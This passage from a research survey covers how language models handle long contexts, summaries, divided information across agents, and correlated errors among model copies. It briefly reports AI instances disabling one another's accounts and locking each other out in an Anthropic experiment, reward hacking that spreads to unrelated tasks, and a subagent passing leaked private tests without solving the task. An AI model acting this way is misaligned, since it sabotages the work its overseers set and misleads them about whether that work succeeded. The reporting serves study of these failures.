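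Researchers have since reduced the problem by changing how they train models. One method hides words in the middle of a text and trains the model to fill them in from the words on both sides. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared such methods on four tests and found that they work only if training makes the model predict the first item from the second. Even then, there was little sign that the model stored a single fact it could use in either direction. It seemed to store the two directions separately in its weights, which would mean that these methods in effect teach it each fact twice.

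Models can also have trouble combining two facts they have stored. In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts in separate documents. One document might name a person's spouse and another the city where the spouse was born. They asked the models for the birthplace of the person's spouse. The models could answer when they were able to write out the steps, but when they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance unless the two facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt.

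A likely reason is that a model computes each word in a fixed number of layers. To answer immediately, it has to find the spouse early enough to leave layers for finding the city. If it writes the spouse's name first, the name is in the context, and the model can use all its layers to find the city.

Invented facts were an unusually hard case. In a 2025 follow-up, Balesni and colleagues found that models could combine an invented fact with a real one from their original training. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts*, Greenblatt (2026) tested only real facts. One question was which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (He was 86, and element 86 is radon.) Without writing out any reasoning, GPT-4 answered about 10% of the two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. On three-step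 questions, they scored 4%, 7% and 34%, respectively. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance.

Training aimed at this ability also helps. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), a small model with 1.5 billion weights learned to work through intermediate steps internally and performed about as well on two-step questions as the same model did with written reasoning. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites controlled evidence that models can sometimes retrieve the connecting fact before they write anything.

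Current models usually write out their reasoning on hard problems, so the two-step weakness matters much less in practice than in the laboratory. Written reasoning helps less with the reversal curse, because a model can write down only what it can retrieve. If "acetone" doesn't lead it to retrieve the sealant, longer reasoning may not either. It could go through every sealant it can recall and check what damages each, but it would need some reason to start with sealants.

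### When the work outgrows the window

The largest models now accept about a million tokens, but a job that lasts for days can produce far more, so the agent has to continue from a summary of its earlier work. Developers call this compaction. According to *Slipstream* (2026), compaction is now routine, and agent systems do it well before the context window is full because models become less reliable as it fills. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on difficult web searches, Anthropic compacted the history at 200,000 tokens, a fifth of the model's limit.

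*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) points out that each new summary also builds on the last one. On a long job, an agent may therefore rely on a summary of a summary of a summary. This resembles the layered summaries of a large archive, except that one agent writes them all.

A summary can leave out details that its reader can't recover, and *KVMem* (2026) argues that the writer can't reliably prevent this because it doesn't know which details later steps will need. For example, a summary might record that a pressure gauge read 41 but omit the three failed attempts before that reading, which matter only if someone later asks whether the gauge is reliable.

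Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured how much compaction costs. Their method had four steps:

1. They collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in three runs out of three. The tasks were web searches, software repairs, and office work with files.
2. They stopped each job a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through.
3. One of twelve models cut the history to about a tenth of its length.
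4. The agent carried on from the summary, with at most as many further steps as the original successful run had used.

On average the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks. With summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve, it finished 68.5%.

These figures probably overstate the damage in ordinary use. Under the step limit, an agent that repeated even a little work could run out of steps, whereas in practice it would often just take longer. Some runs would also have failed even without a summary. An agent that solves a task nine times in ten will pass three trials in a row 73% of the time and still fail the fourth one time in ten. But these two effects seem unlikely to explain a loss of more than 40%.

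The summaries failed in two main ways. When a summary left out something critical, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat work it had already done. Other summaries changed the meaning of what they kept, most often by presenting a tentative finding as settled. Chen and colleagues found this error in 57% of the runs that ended early with a wrong or incomplete result and in 46% of those that ran out of steps.

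The effect of later compaction also depended on the type of work. As compaction came later, success fell from 53% to 35% in the web searches but rose from 64% to 86% in the software repairs. An agent repairing a program can open the files and see what it has changed, while what an agent learns from searching mostly exists only in the history. Even without any summary, an agent that took over a program three quarters of the way through succeeded 72% of the time.

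Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 also support this. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild a program from scratch using only the finished version and its documentation. Anthropic let the model work through five episodes, each starting with an empty context and the code from the previous one. The rebuilt program passed 83% of the hidden tests after the first episode and 93% after the fifth. So a model can make steady progress on a very long job without remembering most of it, as long as the work itself is a record of what it has done.

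Finished work is a poor record of danger, though, because it usually doesn't show the approaches the agent abandoned, such as one that nearly deleted a database. Chen and colleagues list rejected alternatives and unresolved next steps among the things that the program's files don't preserve and the summary has to include. The best protection is to keep the full history somewhere the agent can search. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a new way for its coding agent to preserve and retrieve context when the window fills, where earlier models relied on compaction.

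### How far this resembles structural secrecy

Vaughan's term applies to overseers who misjudge a problem because they depend on other people's accounts of it. It doesn't fit a model that fails to connect a fact on page 40 of a file with another on page 900, because the model has the whole file and nobody has softened it. A better comparison is a surgeon who has every test result and misreads them. This kind of failure is evidence that gathering GM's records in one place would not have been enough by itself to connect the slipping key with the disabled airbags, although a current model might well have connected them.

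Compaction is much closer to what Vaughan described. The later steps of a job rely on conclusions from the earlier ones, without most of the material behind them. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that nobody can detect the summarizer's mistakes from the summary alone. A summary that turns a suspicion into a finding has the same effect as the manager leaving the engineers' uncertainty out of the briefing on Columbia's wing. In an agent, the limit on length is enough to cause this, even without a schedule, budget or nervous subordinate.

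After that, the agent is worse off than NASA in one way and better off in another. NASA's reviewers could telephone the engineers, while an agent can't question its earlier self once the program has deleted the text. But a developer can save an agent's full history for almost nothing, whereas NASA would have had to reorganize its safety offices to get an independent look at the foam. The agent still has to suspect that the summary is missing something before it checks that history. Human supervisors who follow the job by reading its summaries have the same problem, and they are the closest match to the overseers Vaughan had in mind.

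### Whether the shortfall is shrinking

The case for a superhuman mind depends on models failing less often as they become more capable, not on how well they perform today. When researchers keep the test the same, failures usually do become rarer. On the GraphWalks collecting task at a million tokens, Mythos Preview fell 4.5 points short of a perfect score and Mythos 5 fell 2.5 points short. On the chaining task, which requires joining facts, the shortfall shrank from 25.7 points to 20.6, a smaller proportional improvement.

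Newer models also write more useful summaries. Chen and colleagues tested an older and a newer model from each of three families, and success rose in all three, from 51.5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro to 65.5% with Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 48.5% with Qwen 3.7 Plus to 54.5% with Qwen 3.8 Flash, and from 52% with GLM 5.2 to 57% with GLM 5.3 Flash. The gains are more striking because developers usually give the "Flash" label to their lighter, cheaper models.

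The latest papers alone would give a gloomier impression, because researchers replace each test that models pass with a harder one, so the best models always do badly on some current test. In 2023, one could reasonably have argued that a model would overlook a warning in the middle of a long file, but models now find a plain warning easily. Connecting a few scattered facts may become easy for them too. A person who read 100,000 tokens once, without taking notes, would do far worse than these models at most of the tasks above, so the models are arguably already superhuman at this kind of memory.

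The trend is less reassuring for problems that depend little on skill. A better summarizer makes better guesses about what will matter later, but the argument in *KVMem* applies even to a perfect summarizer. The reversal curse seems to depend on what a model is trained to predict, so developers may have to remove it deliberately instead of relying on scale.

*MINTEval* (2026) tests how agents remember long histories full of similar items. With the entire history in context, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite recalled single items with over 80% accuracy, far ahead of a weaker model. It lost most of that lead when both models had to work from notes or retrieved passages, because they could use only what those contained. A more capable model that also wrote the notes might keep more of its advantage, as the newer summarizers in Chen's test did. But the results suggest that greater ability helps an AI less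 when it works mainly from its own records than when it can see everything, and very long jobs push it towards relying on those records.

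## Experiments on models that must share information or delegate

When a job involves more material than one agent's context can hold, a developer can divide the material among several agents. Each agent then has to decide what to tell the others, and the group can fail even if every member reasons well about what it has read. Researchers measure the effect of dividing information by splitting it among a group and comparing the group's results with those of a single model that has all of it. Most of the groups they have tested were copies of one model, so the members had the same skills and goal.

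### The hidden-profile test

The design comes from social psychology, where Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden profile in 1985. In this task, the facts that everyone in a group knows favour a wrong answer, but the group can find the right one by pooling the facts that individual members hold alone. Human groups do badly at it. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that they spent much more of their discussion on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member knew.

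Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted the design for language models. In one of their tasks, four agents must choose where to send people in an evacuation: West City, East Town or North Hill. All four agents see the same seven facts. West City lies across a bridge and has hotels ready with supplies. East Town lies through a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers. North Hill has a driveway and walking trails, but a mudslide blocks the trails, and the only building on offer is a school without much privacy. On these facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice. Each agent also has one fact that the others lack:

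- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading to the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together mean that the bridge may soon be under water, and the other two mean that the tunnel is probably impassable. That leaves the driveway to North Hill. An agent that has been told only that a truck was on its way has no reason to change its choice, and nobody tells the agents that the others have different information.

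Li and colleagues gave three such tasks to groups of people and to groups of GPT-4.1 agents. People answered correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after it, while people who had all the facts from the start scored 60.4%. GPT-4.1 agents went from 0.8% to 23.3%, and scored 73.3% when they had all the facts. The model therefore did better than people when it had all the facts, but discussion made up less than a third of what its groups lost by dividing them, compared with about half for the human groups.

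To test more models, the researchers built HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks. They wrote three themselves, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents scored at least 80% with all the facts and at most 20% with only their own share. Across 15 models, groups whose members each had only part of the information chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro groups did best, at 67.1%, but a single Gemini 2.5 Pro agent with all the information scored 98.1%.

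The 50-point difference measures how well a group recovers when the facts all its members know are misleading. The researchers chose tasks in which this happens, so the difference doesn't estimate how often divided knowledge misleads a group in ordinary work. Misleading common facts are still the relevant case for accidents, since what General Motors' engineers all knew about the ignition switch also misled them.

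### Bringing the facts out

The agents might have failed to mention their private facts, or they might have mentioned them and reasoned badly. Li and colleagues separated these possibilities by running 18 of the tasks under different arrangements:

| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes what everyone has said after each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
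| Structured protocol | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent states all its facts in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Both models nearly always reasoned correctly once all the facts had been shared. In ordinary discussion, the weaker groups agreed on the popular answer before anyone mentioned the private facts. Agents in the better groups said when a point was new to them and asked what else the others knew.

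In each of the structured protocol's two discussion rounds, every agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarizes the best evidence and the remaining doubts, and votes. The agents are not told that they hold different facts, or required to disclose everything. The protocol's benefit may be smaller on other tasks, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55% in ordinary discussion across all 65 tasks but only 17% on these 18.

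Other remedies helped less. In the three original tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored 36.7% when warned in their instructions that others might have different information, and 46.7% when instructed to share everything. Longer discussion helped up to 15 rounds, but accuracy fell back to 13.3% at 20 rounds. Larger groups generally did worse, with accuracy falling from 51.4% in groups of three to 2.3% in groups of seven. However, groups of six did better than groups of five, and the researchers had only a handful of tasks for most sizes.

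Telling one of the four agents to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Gemini's agents were already sharing information well on those tasks, so an opponent mostly hindered them. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) reports that discussion helps less when agents who disagree don't say so.

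A moderator that responds to the discussion can do better than a fixed script. In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), each agent reported after every message how likely it thought each option was. A separate program used these reports to detect disagreement, repetition and early agreement without new evidence, then chose the next move, such as challenging the favourite or asking the agent that had spoken least for its facts. Groups with a rule-based moderator averaged 83% on HiddenBench tasks across 12 models, compared with about 26% for groups that took turns and about 70% for agents that had all the facts but didn't discuss them. Of the moderator's four moves, calling on the quietest agent mattered most.

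The moderated groups therefore beat agents that could see everything, which challenges the view that one mind with all the facts must do best. But the comparison wasn't entirely even, because the moderator could try every possible move and compare the results before committing to one, which takes far more computation than reading the facts once. The moderated scores are also all multiples of 1/45, which suggests they cover 45 tasks instead of all 65.

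### Larger groups and real documents

HiddenBench gives four agents about a dozen short facts. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 2 to 100 copies of the same model on 30 calculations, such as finding the largest number in a list, keeping running totals and sorting. Each copy received an equal share of the data and could exchange messages or files freely, and every copy had to give the answer. The best of three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded 36.9% of the time.

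The researchers also gave all the data to a single instance. The amount of data grew with the size of the group, so the single instance had a harder job in each row of this table, which shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B:

| Number of copies | Simplest tasks: one instance | Simplest tasks: group | Hardest tasks: one instance | Hardest tasks: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
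| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

A developer would usually divide a job because it is too big for one instance. The single instance was struggling by the last rows of the table, but the group did even worse.

The copies organized themselves quite sensibly but made mistakes later. When they had to find the largest number, nearly all of them sent their results to one copy without being told to. In 37% of the analysed runs, copies answered before hearing from enough of the others. One copy submitted 208 instead of 114 after contacting only 28 of the 100 other copies. In 30% of the runs the copies ended with different answers, and in 29% they had received all the data but miscalculated. Some runs failed in more than one way.

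These tasks provide little evidence about industrial accidents, because a few lines of ordinary code would solve most of them and the three models are well behind the best current ones. They are better evidence on the principal-agent problem, because the copies shared a goal and had no reason to mislead one another, yet they performed much worse than a single instance.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, used more realistic material: contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. For each problem they found a minimal set of decisive facts, meaning that the facts together settled the answer and that removing any one of them left it unsettled. They then compared three conditions:

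1. One model receives all the decisive facts.
2. The members of a team each receive some of the decisive facts.
3. The members of the team receive documents that contain those facts and have to find them.

Across eight models, dividing the facts among a team lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points, and making the team find those facts in documents lowered it by another 19.9. The first figure is the better estimate of the effect of dividing the facts. Adding the two would exaggerate the advantage of a single AI, because the researchers gave the single model the decisive facts, and a real single AI would have to find them too.

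Part of the loss came from the questions that members asked. In the finance problems, a coordinating agent picked a colleague and asked it a specific question. Nearly all the colleagues who held decisive facts got to speak, but the questions were often too narrow to draw out everything they knew. When one colleague held most of the facts, the coordinator did especially badly compared with a team whose members spoke in turn. Listing the topics that the colleague knew about in each question, and asking it to cover them all, cut this extra disadvantage from 15.5 points to 5.9. Dai's loyal copies, which could simply ask each other, would face the same difficulty.

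Sharing more information could also do harm. In one team arrangement for solving tax problems, some members had no decisive facts. When the researchers gave those members background documents, the team's success rate fell from 69.7% to 22.5%. Deleting their messages before the final decision brought it back to 68.9%. An ideal team would have ignored these useless messages, but the models making the final decisions evidently did not.

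### What a message has to contain

Completely honest agents can still fail to combine what they know if their messages have the wrong content. Suppose one agent knows which of two types of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse sent. If both types are equally likely, each agent will correctly put the chance of a match at 50%, whichever type it has seen. They learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but if they exchange the types, they will know whether the order and the shipment match.

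Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, turn this example into a measure of how much is lost when agents report probabilities instead of evidence:

loss = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U).

H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer Y. S is what everyone knows, P is the set of the agents' individual probabilities, and U is all the evidence behind them. For the connectors, the probabilities leave one bit of uncertainty and the evidence leaves none, so the loss is one bit. When each agent's evidence is a separate clue to the same answer, as with three independent sensors on one machine, a simple formula can combine the probabilities exactly, so the loss is zero.

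In nine versions of a test with Qwen3.5-27B, the predicted loss was within 0.03 bits of the observed loss. In a task about whether products met customers' orders, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 right answers out of 60, while forwarding the specifications gave 60 out of 60. A verdict such as NASA's "acceptable risk" can likewise be accurate given what its writer knew but omit what a reader with other knowledge would need.

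Agents also have to select the right evidence. In a second task, one agent held a manual of up to 64 entries and another knew the error code to look up. When their messages could total only 64 tokens, they were right 100 times out of 100 if the agent with the code first asked for the entry, and 74 times if the agent with the manual had to send whatever would fit. Encoding the whole manual compactly enough to fit in one message worked as well as asking, which is an advantage for copies of an AI that can agree on such an encoding.

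A model that received all the information could still answer incorrectly. Qwen3.5-27B received an entire 1,024-entry manual in compact form and answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 correctly when the researchers let it reason for longer.

### Instructions for subagents

In the experiments so far, researchers decided who knew what. An agent that delegates makes that decision itself when it writes its subagents' instructions. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this. Each of its 110 scenarios lists two to six roles, such as a programmer and a reviewer, and seven to thirteen pieces of information. The model first identifies which pieces each role needs and then writes the instructions. It passes only if every role gets everything it needs and nothing else.

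The 33 models tested passed 17.2% of the time on average. GPT-5.5 passed 62.0% of the time, compared with 42.7% and 35.7% for two later GPT-5.6 models and 31.4% for Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 did poorly despite its strong programming skill.

Most of the extra information was probably harmless, so these pass rates make delegation look riskier than it is. Omissions matter more for safety. Models often left the general background of a job out of a subagent's instructions, even though every role needed it. Depending on how the work was organized, they omitted it for 12% to 39% of the subagents doing the work and 17% to 45% of those reviewing it. A reviewer without the background is like an inspector who is told to check that a tank's welds are smooth but doesn't know the tank will hold acid.

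Some extra information does cause problems. If a lead agent gives a programmer the private tests meant for the reviewer, the programmer can write code that passes those tests without solving the task.

Sun and colleagues scored the written instructions but didn't run the subagents, so they couldn't measure how many of the mistakes would have mattered. A good subagent might open the project's files and find the background it needs. They also wrote the answer key, and another team might disagree about what a reviewer needs. Still, the lead agent in these tests had all the information and no budget to protect or bad news to hide, yet it often failed to work out what another agent would need to know.

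### One agent or several at the same cost

Groups of agents often look better than single agents because they use more computation. Tran and Kiela removed this advantage by giving both the same number of reasoning tokens. On multi-step general-knowledge questions, they compared one agent with five kinds of group, including a chain of workers, a debate and a panel with a judge. Unlike the agents in HiddenBench, the workers were copies with the same trained knowledge, and the researchers didn't deliberately hide facts from them, so any loss came from dividing the reasoning and passing messages.

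With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% across four models and two sets of questions, while the groups averaged between 33.3% and 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the best kind of group nearly matched the single agent, scoring 42.3% against 42.6%. Debate sometimes beat the single agent when both used the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Groups had a clear advantage only with 100 tokens, which was too few for either the groups or the single agent to reason usefully.

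Under the data processing inequality, a group can still do better than a single agent that uses its context badly. The researchers tested this by corrupting the agents' text. When they replaced 30% of it with random tokens, the single agent still did better. At 70%, a chain of agents did better, apparently because working in steps helped separate signal from noise. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics narrowed the single agent's lead but didn't reverse it.

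Gemini 2.5 Flash's results show why the chain usually lost. On 124 questions only the single agent was right, and on 72 only the chain was. The chain considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates. This sometimes helped it find an answer the single agent had missed, but more often it drifted from the question. In 23 cases it had the right answer in its notes but gave a different one.

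So for current models, keeping a job in one context when it fits is a sensible default, as we would expect from the single-mind argument. Developers often have good reasons to split a job anyway. They may want a faster answer or be willing to pay for more computation, and the largest jobs won't fit in one context.

### Exchanging internal states

A defender of the single-mind argument can reply that these agents were limited by having to write to each other. Copies of a model could instead share their internal states directly, as Patel suggested for his imagined company.

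The usual method relies on the key-value cache, which stores numbers the model computes for every token at each layer so that it can consult earlier text without processing it again. A program can give one copy's cache to another copy, which can then continue as if it had read the text itself. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of such methods, lists nine systems that pass caches between agents. Passing caches would deal with the main failure in HiddenBench, because the sender would no longer have to judge which facts are worth mentioning.

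In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested whether the caches carry facts. One copy of a model saw four invented pairs of nonsense words, and a second copy had to answer a question about the pairs without seeing them. Qwen3-8B answered all 1,500 questions correctly when the second copy received a cache containing the relevant pairs. When the cache contained irrelevant pairs, it scored about 24%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

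On ordinary tests of mathematics and science, by contrast, the receiver could already see the question, and swapping in a cache from another question made almost no difference to its score. On one set of medical questions, blanking the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points, while replacing it with the wrong one lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver seems to have benefited from having a normal cache, whatever it contained. The system's developers had credited its gains to the "thoughts" that the agents exchanged, but this test gives little support to that explanation. Cheng and colleagues also ran the nonsense-word test on two other published systems. One passed on part of the information, and the other passed on none that they could detect.

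A cache also has to be fairly complete if the receiver hasn't seen the original text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, divided a model's cache into 288 parts and deleted some of them. A receiver that could also read the text did nearly as well with 10 parts as with all 288, but one without the text still did badly with 150. So a heavily trimmed cache, like a short summary, can fail when the receiver has no other source.

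The same researchers trained a converter that lets different models read each other's caches. In one experiment, two agents read separate documents before anyone had asked a question, and a third agent later answered using both caches. The third agent did better this way than when it had all the documents as text. The converter's training included the same kind of task, which may explain part of the gain, but the experiment comes close to what Patel had in mind.

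*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) tested caches on the HiddenBench tasks with a small model, Qwen3-4B. Groups that passed caches solved 33.8% of the tasks, against 23.1% for groups that wrote to each other. The difference is only seven tasks out of 65, and the statistical evidence for it is weak. But in Babu's experiments, which used a different setup, the same model solved only 36.9% when it had all the facts, so the caches may have conveyed most of the information this model could use. A stronger model would be a better test.

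Direct exchange would therefore remove much of the loss from summaries, at least between exact copies, but it would not remove the limit on how much one instance can use. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes how to join one agent's cache to another's in a single continuous sequence, where each cache takes up as much room as the text it came from. An instance that collected the full caches of 500 readers would have a context as long as if it had read everything itself, and would face the usual difficulties models have in connecting scattered facts in long texts. People also cannot read a cache, so supervisors who could have noticed a missing warning in an agent's messages would have no messages to check.

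### Mixed groups and stronger models

A single AI, in the sense of one set of weights, would work as a group of copies, so tests on copies match it most closely. Members of a mixed group of models vary in skill and in how they read instructions, so a failure could come from a weak member as well as from divided knowledge. They may also catch more of one another's mistakes. Babu and colleagues found that moderation still worked when they replaced each agent with a different model, and that groups combining strong models from different developers generally gained the most. In one of Park's experiments, changing only the model that made the final decision reversed the ranking of two ways of organizing the discussion. We therefore can't assume that results for copies hold for mixed groups, or the other way round.

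It is harder to say whether better models will lose less when their knowledge is divided among them. In the following tests, reasoning has improved much faster than the ability to share facts. On HiddenBench, the GPT-5 models were not much better at pooling facts than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Babu and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen3. From the smallest to the largest, accuracy rose from 35.9% to 82.6% when the models had all the facts, but only from 18.5% to 28.2% when they had to share them through ordinary discussion. The more recent DeepSeek-v4-Pro scored 95.4% with all the facts and 43.1% after discussion.

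One explanation is that developers have mostly trained models to work alone. Park and colleagues trained a small model, with 7 billion weights, on team problems and rewarded it only for the quality of the final decision. The coordinating agent, which had questioned every member of its team on 81% of problems before training, learned to question them all, and its score rose from 12.0% to 22.4%. On a different set of legal problems it still questioned everyone, but its score rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%. In a second experiment, training without a coordinator carried over better. After the model practised the financial problems in teams of two or three, its score in teams of four rose from 33.5% to 41.1%.

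These gains are modest, but they came from a small model and a simple reward, and the structured protocol achieved more with a few lines of instructions. Developers could probably remove much of the gap measured by HiddenBench if they tried. The easiest remedy is to have every agent state everything it knows, which works because the agents in HiddenBench know so little. Agents that had divided an archive the size of General Motors' couldn't do that. They would have to learn which facts another agent might need, and the background documents in Park's tax problems show how harmful it can be to share too much.

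## Parallel copies of one model: experiments and one investigated incident

Developers often run many copies of one model at once without splitting information among them. A company might assign 500 instances to 500 support tickets, or give 20 instances the same hard problem and keep the best result. The copies act differently often enough to interfere with each other, but they also make so many of the same mistakes that they are poor at checking each other's work. People are especially inclined to call such a group "one AI", though the name would fit better if the copies always acted alike.

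### How copies come to differ

A model usually chooses its words with some randomness, so copies given the same long job can make different early choices, and these can have large effects. Suppose two copies are repairing the same program, and each is equally likely to start by reading the error log or by restarting the server. If one reads the log and the other restarts the server, which clears the log, only the first will see the line that explains the fault. The two will then probably make different repairs.

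Instructions can divide copies more sharply. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three instances of the same Claude model had four hours to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. Anthropic didn't tell them about one another. With every model it tested, the instances soon assumed somebody was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down one another's work.

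These instances shared the same values from training, but each took its immediate goal from its instructions. Dai's company of loyal copies would therefore need compatible orders as well as a common loyalty, and two departments could easily issue conflicting orders by accident. Newer models handled the conflict better. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or never settled, whereas instances of Claude Mythos 5 agreed on a truce in 98% of 120 runs, though some of these truces came only after one copy had locked the others out.

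Copies also come to have different information as they work, because each builds up its own notes and files and can lose them separately. During the attack on Hugging Face, some agents' systems reset to an earlier state, but the messages they had posted for the others survived. After a reset, an agent could have less information about its own recent work than the other agents did.

Further training changes the weights themselves, which can affect behavior well beyond the subject of the training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites several studies in which models that learned to cheat on some training tasks later cheated on unrelated ones. If a developer retrained only the copies that handle invoices, those copies might come to behave differently from the rest on other tasks too.

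### Random and consistent mistakes

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a model disagrees with itself by running each model at least 30 times on the same question and splitting its errors into a consistent part and a random part. For example, two models might inspect the same 100 welds many times and both be right 80% of the time. Model A's errors are consistent if it misjudges the same 20 welds on every run, while Model B's are random if it misjudges any given weld on one run in five.

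If a right judgement scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, a weld that a model judges correctly with probability p contributes an average error of 1 − p, which splits into two terms:

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the squared bias, or consistent error, and the second is the variance, or random error. Model A's average error of 0.2 is all bias, while Model B's is 0.04 bias and 0.16 variance. Hägele and colleagues call the random share of the total error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for Model A and 0.8 for Model B. They scored software repairs this way and used a related formula for multiple-choice questions.

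The split determines whether extra copies help. If five copies vote on each weld, the majority will be right 94% of the time with Model B, but still 80% of the time with Model A.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors. Harder questions often lead to longer reasoning, so they also compared runs on the same question. Runs longer than the median for that question were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more random.

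Bigger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions the remaining mistakes became more consistent, while on the hardest ones the random share stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. In larger versions of these models, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

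Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AIs will sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their results only partly support this, because error-incoherence measures the share of errors that are random, not how many there are. If a model's error rate fell from 20% to 2% while the random share rose from 50% to 90%, its random error rate would still fall from 10% to 1.8%. The models also date from 2025, and the tasks put nobody at risk. The researchers add that badly chosen training goals could make consistent errors dominate as models improve.

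Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced its variance in proportion to the number of answers and left its bias unchanged. An agent at work often can't average over attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again. Several copies could vote on a plan before one of them carried it out, but that takes more compute, and copies often act alone. If a copy does something reckless on one job in 1,000, a company that runs 1,000 jobs has a 63% chance of at least one such incident, even if the other 999 copies would have avoided the mistake.

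### Mistakes that copies share

*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested how often a second call to the same model repeats the first call's errors when the task is to click on the right point in an image. The second call repeated between 64% and 83% of the errors. On a set of 260 items, GPT-6.1 made 23 errors. When the researchers used disagreement between two calls to flag errors, a second call to GPT-6.1 caught 4 of the 23 and a call to a different model caught 14.

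Part of that advantage came from the different model disagreeing more often, even when GPT-6.1 was right. When the researchers adjusted the alarms so that both checkers let through the same share of answers, the different model caught 9 errors and the second copy caught 6. The result may also depend on the length of the task. Hägele and colleagues found that errors were most consistent on short tasks, and a click is very short, so a second copy may be a better check on a long calculation.

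The evidence on longer work is thin. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of 30 documents and pieces of code, apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The original model did not review significantly better in a new session, without the conversation that had produced the work. Song also discarded one set of reviews because its origin was doubtful.

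Using a different model helps less than expected, because different models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a four-option multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. Models overrated weaker models when judging their answers, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given the same one.

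Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since a well-written wrong option tempts people too, but it still makes voting less useful. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of the 15 scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

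Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes such a group is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even a very large panel would be worth only about 2.6. If copies of one model had a correlation of 0.8, an illustrative figure, nine of them would be worth about 1.2 independent votes.

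Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, but those people were divided on many items, so some of the errors were debatable. Even so, when all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of similar skill who agreed would have been right 99.99% of the time. A manager who saw nine approvals on a plan would probably be much more confident in it than the evidence justified.

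### What independent dissent provides

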